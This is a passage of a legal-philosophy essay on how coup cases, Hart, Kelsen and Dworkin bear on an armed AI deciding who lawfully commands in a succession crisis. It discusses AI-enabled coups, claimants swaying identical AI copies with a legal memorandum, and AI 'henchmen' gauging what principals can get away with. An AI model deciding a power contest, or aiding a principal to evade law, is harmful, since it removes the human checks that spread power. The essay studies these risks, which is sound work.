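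Kramer, in *In Defense of Hart*, offers a way to answer such findings. Officials can differ over details and still uphold a single rule of recognition, because part of that rule requires junior officials to treat their superiors' rulings as binding, and officials criticise anyone who does not. This explains well how a legal system survives disagreement among its judges, but it makes the system depend on everybody knowing who the superior officials are, and rival commanders dispute that.

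### Kelsen's basic norm

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen extended the argument from courts to revolutions. In *Inventing Necessity*, a history of the debate over coups in former British colonies, Kirkby explains Kelsen's theory with a chain of rules. A regulation that lets the police detain people is valid because an emergency powers act authorises it, and the act is valid because the constitution authorises it. The chain stops at the constitution. Kelsen held that a fact alone, such as some people having once signed a document, can never show that anyone ought to do anything. Anyone who treats the constitution as binding must therefore presuppose another norm, that people ought to obey it. Kelsen called this the basic norm, or *Grundnorm*.

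The basic norm resembles Hart's rule of recognition but has a different function. As Dyzenhaus points out in *The Idea of a Constitution*, the content of a rule of recognition varies from country to country with the practice of officials, whereas the basic norm is always the same duty to comply with the constitution. That duty does not settle which constitution a jurist should presuppose when there are two.

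Kelsen applied a principle of effectiveness to revolutions. Suppose republicans overthrow a king. If people by and large behave as the new order requires, jurists presuppose a new basic norm that authorises the republicans to make law. If people do not, the old norm stands and the republicans have committed treason. The legal status of the republicans' proclamation therefore depends on what happens after they sign it. While the fighting lasts, people may not generally obey either order, in which case the theory does not determine who is in command.

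Kelsen treated effectiveness as a condition of legal validity, not as the reason for it. Similarly, a goal in football counts only while the match is in progress, but it is a goal because of the rule about the ball crossing the line. Kelsen also meant the principle of effectiveness as a description for scholars who study legal systems from outside. According to Kirkby, judges misread it as a test for deciding cases.

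### What judges made of effectiveness

The misreading began in Pakistan. On October 7, 1958, President Iskander Mirza annulled the constitution and declared martial law. The Supreme Court was then considering the case of Dosso, a man from Baluchistan whom a council of elders had convicted under a colonial frontier law. A lower court had held that this procedure violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir held that the guarantee no longer existed. He wrote that a revolution that "satisfies the test of efficacy" becomes a basic law-creating fact. Munir treated effectiveness as enough by itself, and he required very little of it, since the new regime was less than three weeks old. The Lex's *The State Vs Dosso & another* dates the ruling to October 27. General Ayub Khan forced Mirza from office that night.

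In *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistan's Application of Kelsen's Grundnorm*, Rasool (2019) argues that the court misconstrued Kelsen, but that an ambiguity in his theory made the mistake more likely. Kelsen held that a legal order must be obeyed "by and large" to be valid, which does not specify how many people must obey, or for how long.

Uganda's judges followed Munir. On April 15, 1966, members of parliament found a draft constitution in their pigeonholes. Soldiers surrounded them during the debate, air force jets circled over the city, and the draft passed by 55 votes to 4. Milton Obote, who had suspended parliament two months earlier, became executive president. The government detained Michael Matovu, a county chief in the kingdom of Buganda, under emergency regulations that depended on the new constitution. In *Uganda v. Commissioner of Prisons, Ex parte Matovu* (1967), three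 High Court judges considered whether that constitution was valid. Oloka-Onyango (2015) recounts in *Ghosts & the Law* that they declined to rule on the legality of Obote's government, which they considered a political question. They then used Kelsen and the Dosso case to uphold the constitution, which in effect validated the government as well. As in Dosso, effectiveness was sufficient, and the judges treated foreign recognition of the government as evidence of it. Oloka-Onyango adds that the judges were under obvious constraints, and cites another scholar's view that refusing would have had dire consequences for them.

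The Rhodesian case is the most useful of the series because the contest was still going on when the courts heard it. Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965 and replaced the colony's 1961 constitution with its own. It kept Daniel Madzimbamuto, an African nationalist, in detention under emergency regulations it had renewed after the declaration. His wife asked the courts whether those regulations were law.

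The Rhodesian High Court upheld the measures necessary to keep order without choosing between the constitutions or deciding whether a new legal order existed. Kirkby reports that one judge accepted Kelsen's test but found the facts ambiguous, because neither Britain nor the new regime had effective control. In January 1968, the colony's appeal court also upheld the regime's power to detain.

In July 1968 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from British colonies, reversed this by four votes to one and held the detention unlawful. Lord Reid, writing for the majority, accepted that many lawful governments had begun as revolutions, but he distinguished Pakistan and Uganda, where no rival government was left. He reasoned that if a usurper became the lawful ruler while the old government was still trying to regain control, the old government would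 be a rebel for asserting its own rights. Under this ruling, a new regime's effectiveness could count only after the contest was over, and until then the old law held. In September the Rhodesian judges refused to follow the ruling and recognised the 1965 constitution. Until the regime gave up power in 1979, the British and Rhodesian courts differed on who lawfully governed Rhodesia.

The Supreme Court of Pakistan abandoned Munir's doctrine in the *Asma Jilani Case* (1972). In March 1969 Ayub Khan, by then president, had written to the army's commander-in-chief, Yahya Khan, that the defence forces must step in. Under the 1962 constitution, a president resigned by writing to the Speaker of the National Assembly, who became acting president, and an election followed within 90 days. Yahya Khan instead proclaimed martial law and abrogated the constitution. He stepped aside on December 20, 1971,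 after East Pakistan had broken away to become Bangladesh.

The question in the case was whether courts could examine a detention under Yahya Khan's martial law regulations, although one of his orders forbade them to. On April 20, 1972, five judges held that courts could, and overruled the Dosso decision. They said the commander of the armed forces had no power to abrogate a constitution he had sworn to defend. Justice Yaqub Ali concluded that Yahya Khan's government had existed in fact but never in law. He used Bangladesh to show that a regime's effectiveness does not make it legal in a country's own courts. The revolution there had plainly succeeded, yet no court in West Pakistan would treat the new state's orders as law. He wrote that a usurper might silence the courts for a time but should be tried for high treason once he could no longer rule by force.

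Yahya Khan had been out of power for four months when the court condemned him. When General Zia-ul-Haq took power in 1977, the court upheld his martial law within months on grounds of necessity. A sceptic could say that the judges were still siding with whoever had succeeded in taking power, and had only stopped admitting it.

The Fiji Court of Appeal's ruling is harder to dismiss in that way, because it went against a government that was still in office. In May 2000 gunmen took the prime minister and other members of parliament hostage. The head of the military, Frank Bainimarama, declared the 1997 constitution abrogated, and a civilian interim government followed. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer whom the violence had driven from his home, asked the courts whether the constitution was still in force. In March 2001 the Court of Appeal held that it was. The judges accepted that a new regime can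 become lawful by being effective, but they required the regime to prove both that it was in control and that the people had accepted it. Obedience out of fear did not count as acceptance.

The interim government had agreed to respect the ruling, so here a court did succeed in Hart's sense, but only partly. The deposed prime minister never got his office back, the President dissolved parliament, and the head of the interim government won the next election.

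### Whether law can outlast a usurper

John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher at Oxford, thought the debate exaggerated the break that a coup makes. The coups in former British colonies left most contracts, land titles and criminal laws unchanged. Finnis explained this in 1973 with a principle, which Kirkby quotes, that a law validly created under the criteria of its time stays valid until it expires or someone repeals it under the criteria in force at the time of repeal. Winning a battle does not repeal a law or make it expire. In his view, judges also keep their authority through a coup, because they were lawfully appointed and the community accepted them, and they should use it for the common good.

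The principle gives a fairly clear result for Pakistan in 1969. Ayub Khan never wrote to the Speaker, so lawyers could argue over whether he was still president or the Speaker had taken his place. But nobody had repealed the rules on succession, and under those rules Yahya Khan was not a candidate.

Dyzenhaus makes a related objection to how Hart and Kelsen picture legal authority. In an image he takes from the scholar Mark Walters, they see law as hanging from a string that runs up from each rule to a higher one, until someone or something outside the law holds the end. If that were right, whoever won power could take hold of the string. Dyzenhaus thinks the authority of law comes instead from principles within the legal order, such as the principle that officials must stay within their legal powers and that judges may check whether they have. On this view, a general who rules by decree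 and bars the courts from reviewing his decrees does not gain that kind of authority by winning power.

Legal positivists, who hold that whether something is law depends on social facts and not on its merit, have a good reply. Hart distinguished which legal system exists in a country from what a particular court must say about it. If the British Parliament enacted that the law of the tsars was still in force in Russia, British courts would have to apply the statute, but Russians would still live under Soviet law. Similarly, Pakistan's judges could declare in 1972 that Yahya Khan's government had never been lawful, and their courts then had to treat it as unlawful, but officials had still enforced his orders for almost three years. Positivists add that calling an order law does not mean approving of it, and a soldier can recognise an order as valid and still refuse it as wicked.

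Finnis's principle also protects land law better than it protects a president's power. According to Kirkby, it allows that after a successful revolution an old rule conferring power may have no authority for the future, even though the laws made under it survive. A rule about who commands the army is one such rule.

Even so, the objection defeats the broad version of the success view, that no legal fact exists whenever force is in dispute. When a general breaks a clear constitution, the law has an answer before and during the coup, and success can at most replace that answer later. The Privy Council reached much the same position without relying on Finnis's philosophy. But neither argument fills the kind of gap Hart described. If the law never settled whether an unread resignation letter takes effect, the principle that the old law continues leaves the question open. The success view is therefore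 weakest when someone openly usurps power and strongest when both claimants rely on the same unclear rule, as the Speaker and the Secretary of State do.

### A forecast that makes itself true

If success makes the law, anyone who says on the night of the attack that the Speaker is in command can only be predicting that the Speaker will win. A law-following AI that took this view would mostly need to know which claimant each military base had declared support for. Old debates about the word "Officer" would be useful to it only for estimating how many commanders they might persuade.

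A court that forecasts whether a new regime will last also influences the outcome, as the Oxford law tutor John Eekelaar pointed out in the debate over Rhodesia. The main evidence that a new regime has taken hold is that officials, especially judges, accept it. The Rhodesian judges were among those officials, so they were creating the evidence they were looking for. Eekelaar concluded that such cases force judges to decide by criteria from outside the existing law.

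An armed system is in the same position, to a greater degree. Suppose a force has 100 units of equal strength, and the larger side wins. Human crews operate 60 units, of which 30 follow the Speaker and 30 follow the Secretary. One AI system controls the other 40. Whichever of the two leaders the system names will have 70 units and win. Its forecast therefore comes true either way, and on the success view, its judgment about who lawfully commands does too.

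The system cannot improve this forecast by gathering more evidence about the human units. Because the side it backs always wins, the probability that the Speaker prevails equals the probability that the system backs the Speaker. The system can therefore predict the outcome only by predicting its own decision. It would choose the winner every time even if it decided by tossing a coin. On this view, the drones that choose between claimants by alphabetical order would also always choose the lawful commander.

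The system decides the outcome even when the human units are unevenly split, unless at least 50 of the 60 back the same claimant. This assumes that a claimant needs the larger force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions because they could keep other forces from intervening. A much smaller automated share might therefore be enough to decide the outcome.

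The system could try to avoid this problem by asking who would prevail if its own units did nothing, since its own choice would not determine the answer. But in the example, the answer is a tie. Even if the humans were split 35 to 25, the success view would give no reason to treat the winner of a contest that never took place as the lawful commander.

Doing nothing is not neutral, because aircraft that wait on the ground for a winner are obeying the Secretary. Human armies face the same difficulty, as in Russia in 1993, when two men claimed to be president and much of the army hesitated.

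The system could instead adopt the Privy Council's rule and stay with the old government until the contest is over. That rule does not depend on a forecast, and it gives a usurper no legal reward for moving fast. It works well against a general who has discarded the constitution. But on the night of the attack the President and Vice President are dead, so there is no old government to stay with. In the resignation case the rule would favour the president, who held office first, even if the chamber had validly removed the president that morning.

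### Why copies do not scatter

Human soldiers also affect the outcome they are trying to predict, but each affects it only slightly, and they do not all judge alike. One sergeant thinks the Speaker's oath was valid, another distrusts the Speaker's party, and a third has a brother at a base that has declared for the Secretary. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on many people to carry out their orders, which spreads power through a society. Automation can remove that spread even if nobody has made the machines loyal to a particular leader, because the machines are copies of one another.

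Statistics gives a rough measure of the difference. Suppose *n* soldiers each judge which claimant is lawful, and any two of their judgments have the same correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one soldier's judgment gives no information about another's, and if *r* is 1, the two always match. When judgments are independent, individual quirks tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average judgment is 1/*n* of the variance of a single one. With correlation, it is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of that variance. The effective number of independent judges is the number of fully independent people whose average would vary by the same amount:

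effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For a force of 1,000, it falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation between any two judgments | Effective number of independent judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding soldiers hardly helps when their judgments are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the force to 2,000 raises the effective number of independent judgments only from 9.91 to 9.96, and no force can exceed 10. The 0.1 is only an illustration. Soldiers hear the same broadcasts and obey the same officers, so the true correlation may be high within a regiment and lower between regiments. A human army probably has far fewer independent judgments than soldiers.

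Identical AI systems are close to the bottom row of the table. Copies of one model that receive the same facts and legal texts will nearly always give the same answer. Answers could vary somewhat because of randomness in the model's output or because different units receive different reports. But engineers have good reasons to remove both sources of variation, since a commander wants weapons that behave predictably and share the same information.

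If a legal question is so finely balanced that any judge is equally likely to favour either claimant, ten independent judges would all choose the same side about once in 500 such crises, whereas 1,000 identical copies of one system would do so every time. The 40 automated units in the earlier example would therefore never split between the claimants. If the system misreads the succession clause, all 40 act on the mistake. A claimant who can shift the system's reading slightly, perhaps with a well-written legal memorandum, gains all 40 units at once, whereas the same memorandum might win over only a few human crews.

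An army that splits 50 to 50 may fight a civil war that a 70 to 30 split might avoid. But a claimant who cannot count on the army has much more reason to negotiate or wait for a court than one who knows how the system will answer.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI systems from several providers. If four suppliers each controlled ten of the 40 units and judged independently, all four would back the same claimant in only one in eight balanced crises. But the suppliers would probably train their models on mostly the same statutes, cases and commentaries. If that gave their judgments a correlation of 0.5, the four suppliers would be equivalent to 1.6 independent judges.

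## The view that a right answer exists even when experts disagree

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart in Oxford's chair of jurisprudence, thought that a claim about the law can be true before officials accept it. He thought such a claim is true if it follows from the best justification of the law a country already has. On this view, the Speaker either lawfully commands the air force on the night of the attack or does not, even if nobody can prove which, and if officers help the wrong claimant win, that claimant is still a usurper.

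Dworkin started from how lawyers argue. In a hard case, each side's lawyer argues that the law already favours the client, and the judge writes an opinion explaining why one side is right. Hardly anyone tells the court that the law doesn't settle the case and that it may decide as it likes. If Hart was right that judges make new law in such cases, much of what lawyers and judges say in them is a pretence.

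Dworkin's first explanation was that law includes principles as well as rules. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance, partly on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. A rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle has weight and can be outweighed by another principle while remaining part of the law. Judges therefore still have principles to apply when no rule settles a case.

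Hart's followers had a good reply. Joseph Raz pointed out that courts must sometimes apply a foreign country's law, and that doing so does not make it part of their own country's law. Similarly, a judge may have a duty to apply a moral principle that is not law. In a 2007 guide to the debate, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro writes that such replies defeated Dworkin's early criticism of Hart but not his later work.

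Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman learning and patience, to show what a full use of rules and principles would involve. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) summarises his method. Hercules lists possible interpretations of past decisions, then discards those that do not fit most of the important decisions or that express no principle of justice. He tests the remaining interpretations against wider and wider areas of law and picks the one that shows the community's record in the best moral light. In the succession dispute, one interpretation might be that elected leaders should come first in line, and another that Congress should never supply the head of the executive.

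### The case against gaps

Dworkin's *No Right Answer?* (1978), later reprinted as "Is There Really No Right Answer in Hard Cases?", examines why people think some legal questions have no answer. His example is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. Few of the legislators had thought about Sundays, and the community is divided on whether signing a contract on one is sacrilege.

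Dworkin began with the word "valid". A judge has a duty to enforce a contract that is valid and a duty not to enforce one that is not. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the negation of "valid", and either a statement or its negation must be true, so the question of whether a contract is valid must have a right answer. The term "Acting President" works the same way. If the Speaker holds that position, officers must obey the Speaker as commander in chief, and otherwise they must not.

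Dworkin argued that lawyers recognise no third category between valid and invalid contracts, and that words like "valid" exist to exclude one. Similarly, a tennis umpire must call a serve in or out, even when the ball lands near the line. A critic might say that lawyers have overlooked a third category, as someone who asks whether Tom is young or old overlooks middle age. A legislature could create one, such as an "inchoate" contract that judges may enforce or not as they see fit, but Dworkin's claim was about the categories lawyers already recognise.

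Other critics accept that there are only two options but hold that sometimes neither is true. One reason they give is that vague words make the law vague. Dworkin answered that a statute's legal effect depends on rules of interpretation as well as on its words. Courts could hold, for example, that a vague statute changes the law only in cases its words clearly cover. "Sacrilegious" would still be vague, but Tom's contract would be valid. If a country similarly presumes that legislators keep their seats until they have clearly left, the six with unread letters are still members. It may be unclear whether a case is clear, but Dworkin thought this showed only that lawyers can be unsure of the answer, which he had never denied.

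Another reason to think that some legal questions have no right answer comes from legal positivism. Let *p* be the statement that Tom's contract is valid, and *L(p)* the statement that some authority has acted to make it valid. If *p* is true only when *L(p)* is, and not-*p* only when *L(not-p)* is, then neither is true when no authority has acted either way. Dworkin found a flaw in this argument. Most positivists hold that *p* is true if and only if *L(p)* is true. When no authority has acted, *L(p)* is false, so *p* is also false, which means that not-*p* is true and Tom's contract is not valid.

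The same reasoning can leave the military without a commander. If no authority has validly put the Speaker or the Secretary in the line of succession, neither is acting President. There is then a right answer about each official's claim, but the pilots still have no one to obey.

Dworkin accepted that an unusual form of positivism would produce gaps in the law. He illustrated this with a game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may call a statement about him true only if Dickens wrote or implied it, and false only if Dickens denied it. Many questions about David then have no answer. Under looser rules, they may also call a statement true if it makes better sense of what Dickens wrote than its opposite does. Far fewer questions then stay open, although David's blood type would be one, since nothing in the novel bears on it. The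 number of gaps in a country's law therefore depends on which rules its lawyers follow, and Dworkin thought that British and American lawyers follow something like the looser ones.

Dworkin thought the most influential argument against right answers was the demonstrability thesis, which says that a claim cannot be true if nobody can prove it even after learning all the facts about events and people's thoughts. The thesis rules out a right answer wherever reasonable lawyers still disagree, but it holds only if no other kind of fact can make a claim true. His counterexample is the Dickens scholars, who cannot prove that one account of David's conduct makes better sense of the novel than another, yet give reasons and can tell when an opponent has a good one. A sceptic who joined their debate would soon have opinions too. Dworkin also imagined a machine that predicted each scholar's opinions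 from blood chemistry. Even if it succeeded, he thought, one scholar's reasons could still be better than another's.

### Why ties should be rare

Dworkin's last step was to claim that, in the United States or Britain, it would be extremely rare for the arguments on two sides to be exactly balanced. In his account, one justification of the law fits better than another if, roughly, someone who believed in it would have enacted more of the settled law. If two fit equally well, the morally superior one is better. A tie therefore requires two justifications that give opposite answers, fit equally well and are equally good morally.

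Arithmetic supports him on fit. If four precedents of equal weight each favour one side or the other at random, they split evenly 37.5% of the time. With 100 precedents, that falls to about 8%, and if the precedents also differ in weight, exact ties become very rare.

The claim is less convincing for the law of command. Dworkin conceded that ties in fit are more likely where there are few settled rules. Even in an old legal system, there is little law on double vacancies, and no court has ruled on the Speaker's place in the line of succession. Hercules could draw on the rest of constitutional law, but its relevance becomes more debatable the further it is from the topic. Near-ties should also be more common in crises than in the law as a whole, because crises are not representative of it.

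### Fit and morality on different scales

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, objected in *The Third Theory of Law* (1977) that sometimes neither side may have the better case, even when the two are not finely balanced. He asked whether a man called James is more like his brother John or his brother Peter. James may resemble John in some ways and Peter in others, and nothing may determine how much each resemblance counts. There may likewise be no way to weigh fit against moral appeal.

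Raz later proposed a test that helps distinguish this situation from a tie. If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. Suppose a lawyer torn between the Speaker and the Secretary of State learns that one more senator in 1886 thought the Speaker was an officer. If the arguments had been tied, this would decide the matter for the Speaker, but few lawyers in that position would think it did.

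Which side wins can depend on the missing exchange rate between fit and political morality. Suppose the best theory for the Speaker scores 8 for fit and 5 for political morality, and the best theory for the Secretary scores 6 and 8. If a point of morality is worth *w* points of fit, the totals are 8 + 5*w* and 6 + 8*w*, so the Secretary wins whenever *w* is more than two thirds. Under Dworkin's 1978 formula, morality only breaks ties in fit, so the Speaker wins. In *Law's Empire* (1986), fit became a rough threshold that a theory must pass before morality decides. The Speaker wins if the threshold is 7, because the Secretary's theory fails it, but the Secretary wins if it is 5, because both theories pass. Hercules would have to defend his threshold on grounds of political morality, about which the lawyers already disagree.

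Dworkin replied that anyone who asserts incomparability has to argue for it. In 1978 he left room for a "problematic type of indeterminacy or incommensurability in moral theory" but thought that nobody had established one. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) added that uncertainty is the natural position for someone who finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive, and that the further claim that no answer exists needs its own argument. He was right, and Mackie's example shows only that incomparability is possible. But the claim that an answer exists needs support too, and a lawyer who finds the arguments inconclusive has not yet established either claim.

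### Lawyers who may be mistaken, insincere or following a plan

Dworkin later distinguished between empirical and theoretical disagreements among lawyers. In an empirical disagreement, they dispute facts, such as whether the clerk read out a resignation letter. In a theoretical disagreement, they agree on such facts but differ on what makes a statement about the law true. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), a nearly finished dam threatened the snail darter, a three-inch fish protected by an endangered species law. The majority of the US Supreme Court followed the text and stopped the dam. The dissenters thought that courts should avoid an absurd result unless Congress had clearly intended it. The four lawyers advising the air force disagree in the same way.

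If agreement among officials determines what makes legal claims true, then officials who disagree about what makes them true have nothing to be right or wrong about. Yet they keep arguing, and Dworkin concluded that they are really arguing about which principles best justify their practice. In *The Grounds of Law*, Duarte d'Almeida (2016) considers this a sound argument against the view Dworkin attributed to Hart, but thinks that Hart did not hold that view.

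Leiter (2009), in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement*, defends positivism by arguing that some of the lawyers who disagree sincerely but mistakenly believe in an answer that does not exist. Others, he argues, know or half know that the law is open, and insincerely present a proposal to change it as a report of what it is. Leiter adds, as Kress had, that lawyers agree on most of the law, so such disputes are a tiny part of legal life. In the 2007 figures he cites, US federal courts resolved only 9,858 of 236,256 cases at trial. Physicists kept the theory of gravity even though they could not reconcile it with the expansion of the universe, and he sees no more reason to abandon positivism over a few cases in the highest courts.

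Shapiro finds it hard to believe that so many experts are confused. Judges may have a political motive to hide that they are making law, but this is generally not true of scholars, who fill the law reviews with arguments about the correct way to read a text. According to *How to Answer Dworkin's Argument from Theoretical Disagreement*, Dale Smith and Barbara Baum Levenbook are among the critics who think Leiter also underestimates how common these disputes are. Leiter defended his explanation again in *Theoretical Disagreements in Law* (2016).

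Such cases are rare, but a dispute over command in a crisis is one of them. Dworkin himself observed that each judicial opinion presents one side as having the better case. If Leiter's explanation is right, judges write this way even when the law does not settle the case. A model trained on their opinions will probably learn to sound just as certain, so its confident tone would be no evidence that a right answer exists.

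On Shapiro's account of such disagreement, the people who designed a legal system had goals for it, and they gave more power to officials they trusted and less to those they did not. An interpreter should first work out how much skill each method of reading requires and how easily officials could abuse it. The interpreter should then infer from the country's institutions what the designers wanted and whom they trusted, and finally choose the method that suits those goals and that level of trust. Where the designers trusted officials little, for example, reading by plain meaning may be better than reading by purpose. Lawyers can disagree at any of these steps without being confused or doing moral philosophy, although the designers' goals and attitudes are matters of historical fact. According to Farrell (2015), Shapiro argues that a later version, his Planning Theory, also explains why disputes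 over method are so stubborn.

This approach gives each claimant some support under the succession clause. The US Constitution divides power in ways that suggest limited trust in officials, which favours a method that is hard to abuse, such as following the plain words. That moderately favours the Speaker. But the framers also distrusted a Congress that could choose the President, which favours the Secretary. Shapiro accepts that shared understandings may be too thin to single out one method, though they usually rule some out. His approach also suggests caution about machines, because if only officials whom the designers trusted may interpret boldly, there is little reason to let a machine they never imagined do so.

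### What a machine would need besides a library

A machine that had read every American statute, judgment and congressional debate would come closer to Dworkin's Hercules than any human lawyer, at least in judging how well a theory fits past law. It would still need a political morality to choose among the theories that fit. If two machines had read the same material, but one gave most weight to having an elected leader in charge and the other to preventing Congress from gaining by a president's removal, they could name different commanders. Reading more law would not resolve that disagreement.

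According to Dworkin, at most one of those machines would be right, but his thesis gives nobody a way to tell which. Leiter points out that the thesis is about what is true, not what anyone can know, since otherwise theoretical disagreement would be impossible. *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, makes a similar complaint. It accepts that, in theory, Hercules may not need to persuade anybody, because a right answer is right however few people believe it, but considers this largely beside the point.

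Officers would need some reason to trust the machine's answer. People can trust a mathematical proof they could never have found themselves, because a simple program can check each step. The answer to a hard legal question can't be checked this way, because a lawyer would have to weigh fit against justice again to find out whether the machine had weighed them correctly. Lawyers who disagreed about the question will also disagree about the result of that check.

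### Caputo's comparison with training

Caputo, a researcher in Oxford, argues that judges and AI models face the same problem of extending past examples to new cases. He compares Dworkin's test of fit with pretraining, in which a model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text. He likens the test of justification to fine-tuning, which makes some possible responses more likely than others. His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to prefer responses that follow a written list of principles.

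Caputo draws on Hart's point that general words have unclear edges, which applies to those principles too. Anthropic researchers once gave a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. Caputo reports that the model detected harmful responses better than one trained on human ratings, but the researchers warned that they had left the interpretation of "good for humanity" to the AI. Caputo recommends ranking the principles, so that some can be used to resolve conflicts among the others, and adding many example cases that members of the public have discussed and decided. The examples would clarify a principle as precedents clarify a statute.

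Pretraining resembles fit only loosely, as Caputo partly acknowledges. Hercules rejects a theory that expresses no principle of justice, however many decisions it matches, whereas pretraining takes in nearly all the text available. Caputo also calls models majoritarian because they tend to repeat the most common view in their training data, while Hercules may conclude that the majority is wrong. If a model names the Speaker because most writers do, its answer reflects a consensus, which on Dworkin's view is different from the law.

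The comparison with justification seems more accurate and is also more troubling, because if fine-tuning supplies the political morality, whoever writes the principles may decide which claimant the machine obeys. Public discussion of cases would spread that power among more people. But they would have to discuss the succession clause before anyone knew which party stood to gain, and if they split over it as the scholars have, the model would pick up the same split from the examples.

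### When equally good judges disagree

Even if a right answer exists, anyone who has reached a view must decide how far to trust it when other good judges disagree. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at assessing it. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Both should become much less confident, because at least one has made a mistake and neither has any special reason to think it was the other. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could reasonably have stayed at $43.

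Adam Elga, who defended the view that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own, thought that political disputes rarely involve peers. People who disagree about abortion also disagree about many connected questions, so each considers the other generally less reliable. A lawyer who interprets the law by its purpose and a colleague who interprets it by its original meaning could each say the same of the other, but each would be using the disputed method to judge the other's reliability. If they judge each other only by learning, care and honesty, they are peers again, and both should become less confident in their answers. They need not conclude that the question has no answer, just as the two friends need not conclude that the bill has no total.

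Thomas Kelly held that the person who has in fact reasoned better from the shared evidence may remain more confident. This fits Dworkin's view, since one of the lawyers may really have the better argument. It is less useful as an instruction for software, because a machine that has misread the clause will also assess its reasoning as sound and remain just as confident.

A machine that is more accurate than individual lawyers can be justified in keeping its answer when some of them disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the start, the machine is right 95% of the time, each lawyer is right 80% of the time, and all of them err independently. The odds that the machine's answer is right start at 19 to 1, and each lawyer who disagrees divides them by four. The probability that the machine is right is then about 83% with one dissenter and 54% with two. With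 three it falls to 23%, and the machine should switch to their answer. Three lawyers who learned the same method from the same teacher would count for less than three independent lawyers, but a machine trained on other lawyers' writings is not fully independent of those lawyers either.

The 95% figure would have to come from a test. On easy questions the interpretive methods mostly agree, so a high score would not show which method to trust when they conflict. On hard questions, the examiners could mark the machine against later court rulings, but Dworkin thought courts can be wrong. The examiners could instead use their own judgment, but then one who reads by established practice would mark "the Speaker" correct and one who reads by purpose would mark it wrong.

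## The view that the law is what the courts will say

Officers who cannot tell which lawyer has the better argument could leave the question to a court and do what it orders. A final judgment binds the parties even if the judges misread the clause, so nobody has to check the court's reasoning before acting on the judgment. If the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the Speaker, the lawyer who favours the Secretary of State could still think the majority was wrong but would advise the pilots to obey the Speaker.

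### Why officials should follow a court that is wrong

Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer, two American legal philosophers, defended this policy in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997). They argued that people disagree about what is just, and that law helps by laying down one answer everybody can plan around. A constitution cannot do this if each official follows a private reading of it, because the old disagreement then comes back as a disagreement about what the constitution means. One reading therefore has to bind everyone, including officials who think it mistaken, since an official who obeys the courts only when he thinks they are right is still following his own reading.

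Suppose two generals each read the constitution correctly 85% of the time, the courts read it correctly 80% of the time, and every question has two possible answers. If each general follows his own independent reading, they will disagree about 26% of the time. If both follow the courts, they will be wrong slightly more often but will never disagree. When the question is who commands, it is usually more dangerous for the generals to obey different commanders than for both to obey the wrong one.

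Alexander and Schauer argued that courts should have the last word on what the Constitution means because judges do not face elections and tend to follow precedent, whereas a new Congress can drop the old one's readings. They defended *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), in which the Supreme Court told Arkansas officials resisting school desegregation that its reading of the Constitution bound them, even though Arkansas had not been a party to the original lawsuit. But their argument shows only that a country needs somebody to have the last word. They accepted that the Constitution cannot settle by itself who that is, since somebody would have to interpret that part of it too. The courts' authority ultimately depends on people accepting it.

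A person can follow the courts without believing that the law is whatever they say. Hart compared courts to the scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but who is trying to apply a scoring rule and sometimes gets it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", and players would have nothing to guide them until the scorer ruled. Alexander and Schauer's argument requires only that court rulings be final, even when they are mistaken.

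### An AI that predicts the ruling

A law-following AI could obey an existing judgment, but difficulty arises when it has to act and no court has ruled. *Law-Following AI* considers letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, but warns that this might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" that could destabilise the legal order if it acted on them. The agent might also conclude that the law is indeterminate. The article presents a more appealing option, which is to have the agent predict how a court would decide. This would tie its behaviour to a human source of authority.

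The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction of what courts will do to people who act in certain ways. Holmes recommended looking at law as a bad man who cares only about the penalties would. *Law-Following AI* models AI henchmen on this bad man. A law-following agent can consistently predict courts too, because it would do so to find out what it must not do, whereas a henchman does so to find out what its principal can do without being penalized. The article adds that prediction may be a sensible way to act under legal uncertainty even if Holmes was wrong about what law is.

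American judges already make such predictions. Federal courts often hear disputes between citizens of different states, and *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938) requires them to apply state law. Where the state's own decisions are inconclusive, the federal court makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. It must not base the guess on a belief that the swing justice takes bribes. *Law-Following AI* proposes similar limits for machines, which should not count on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to grant a pardon. These acts might change the outcome of a case, but they don't affect whether the conduct was legal.

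An Erie guess is much safer than a guess about who commands the air force. It decides one lawsuit, and the state's highest court can reject it in a later case. In most states, the federal court can also send the question to that court instead of guessing. No court can undo a bombing raid, and the raid may change what the judges later decide. If the drones obey the Speaker and the case takes six months, the Speaker will already have been running the country for that long when the judges rule. They may hesitate to undo that even if nobody has threatened them.

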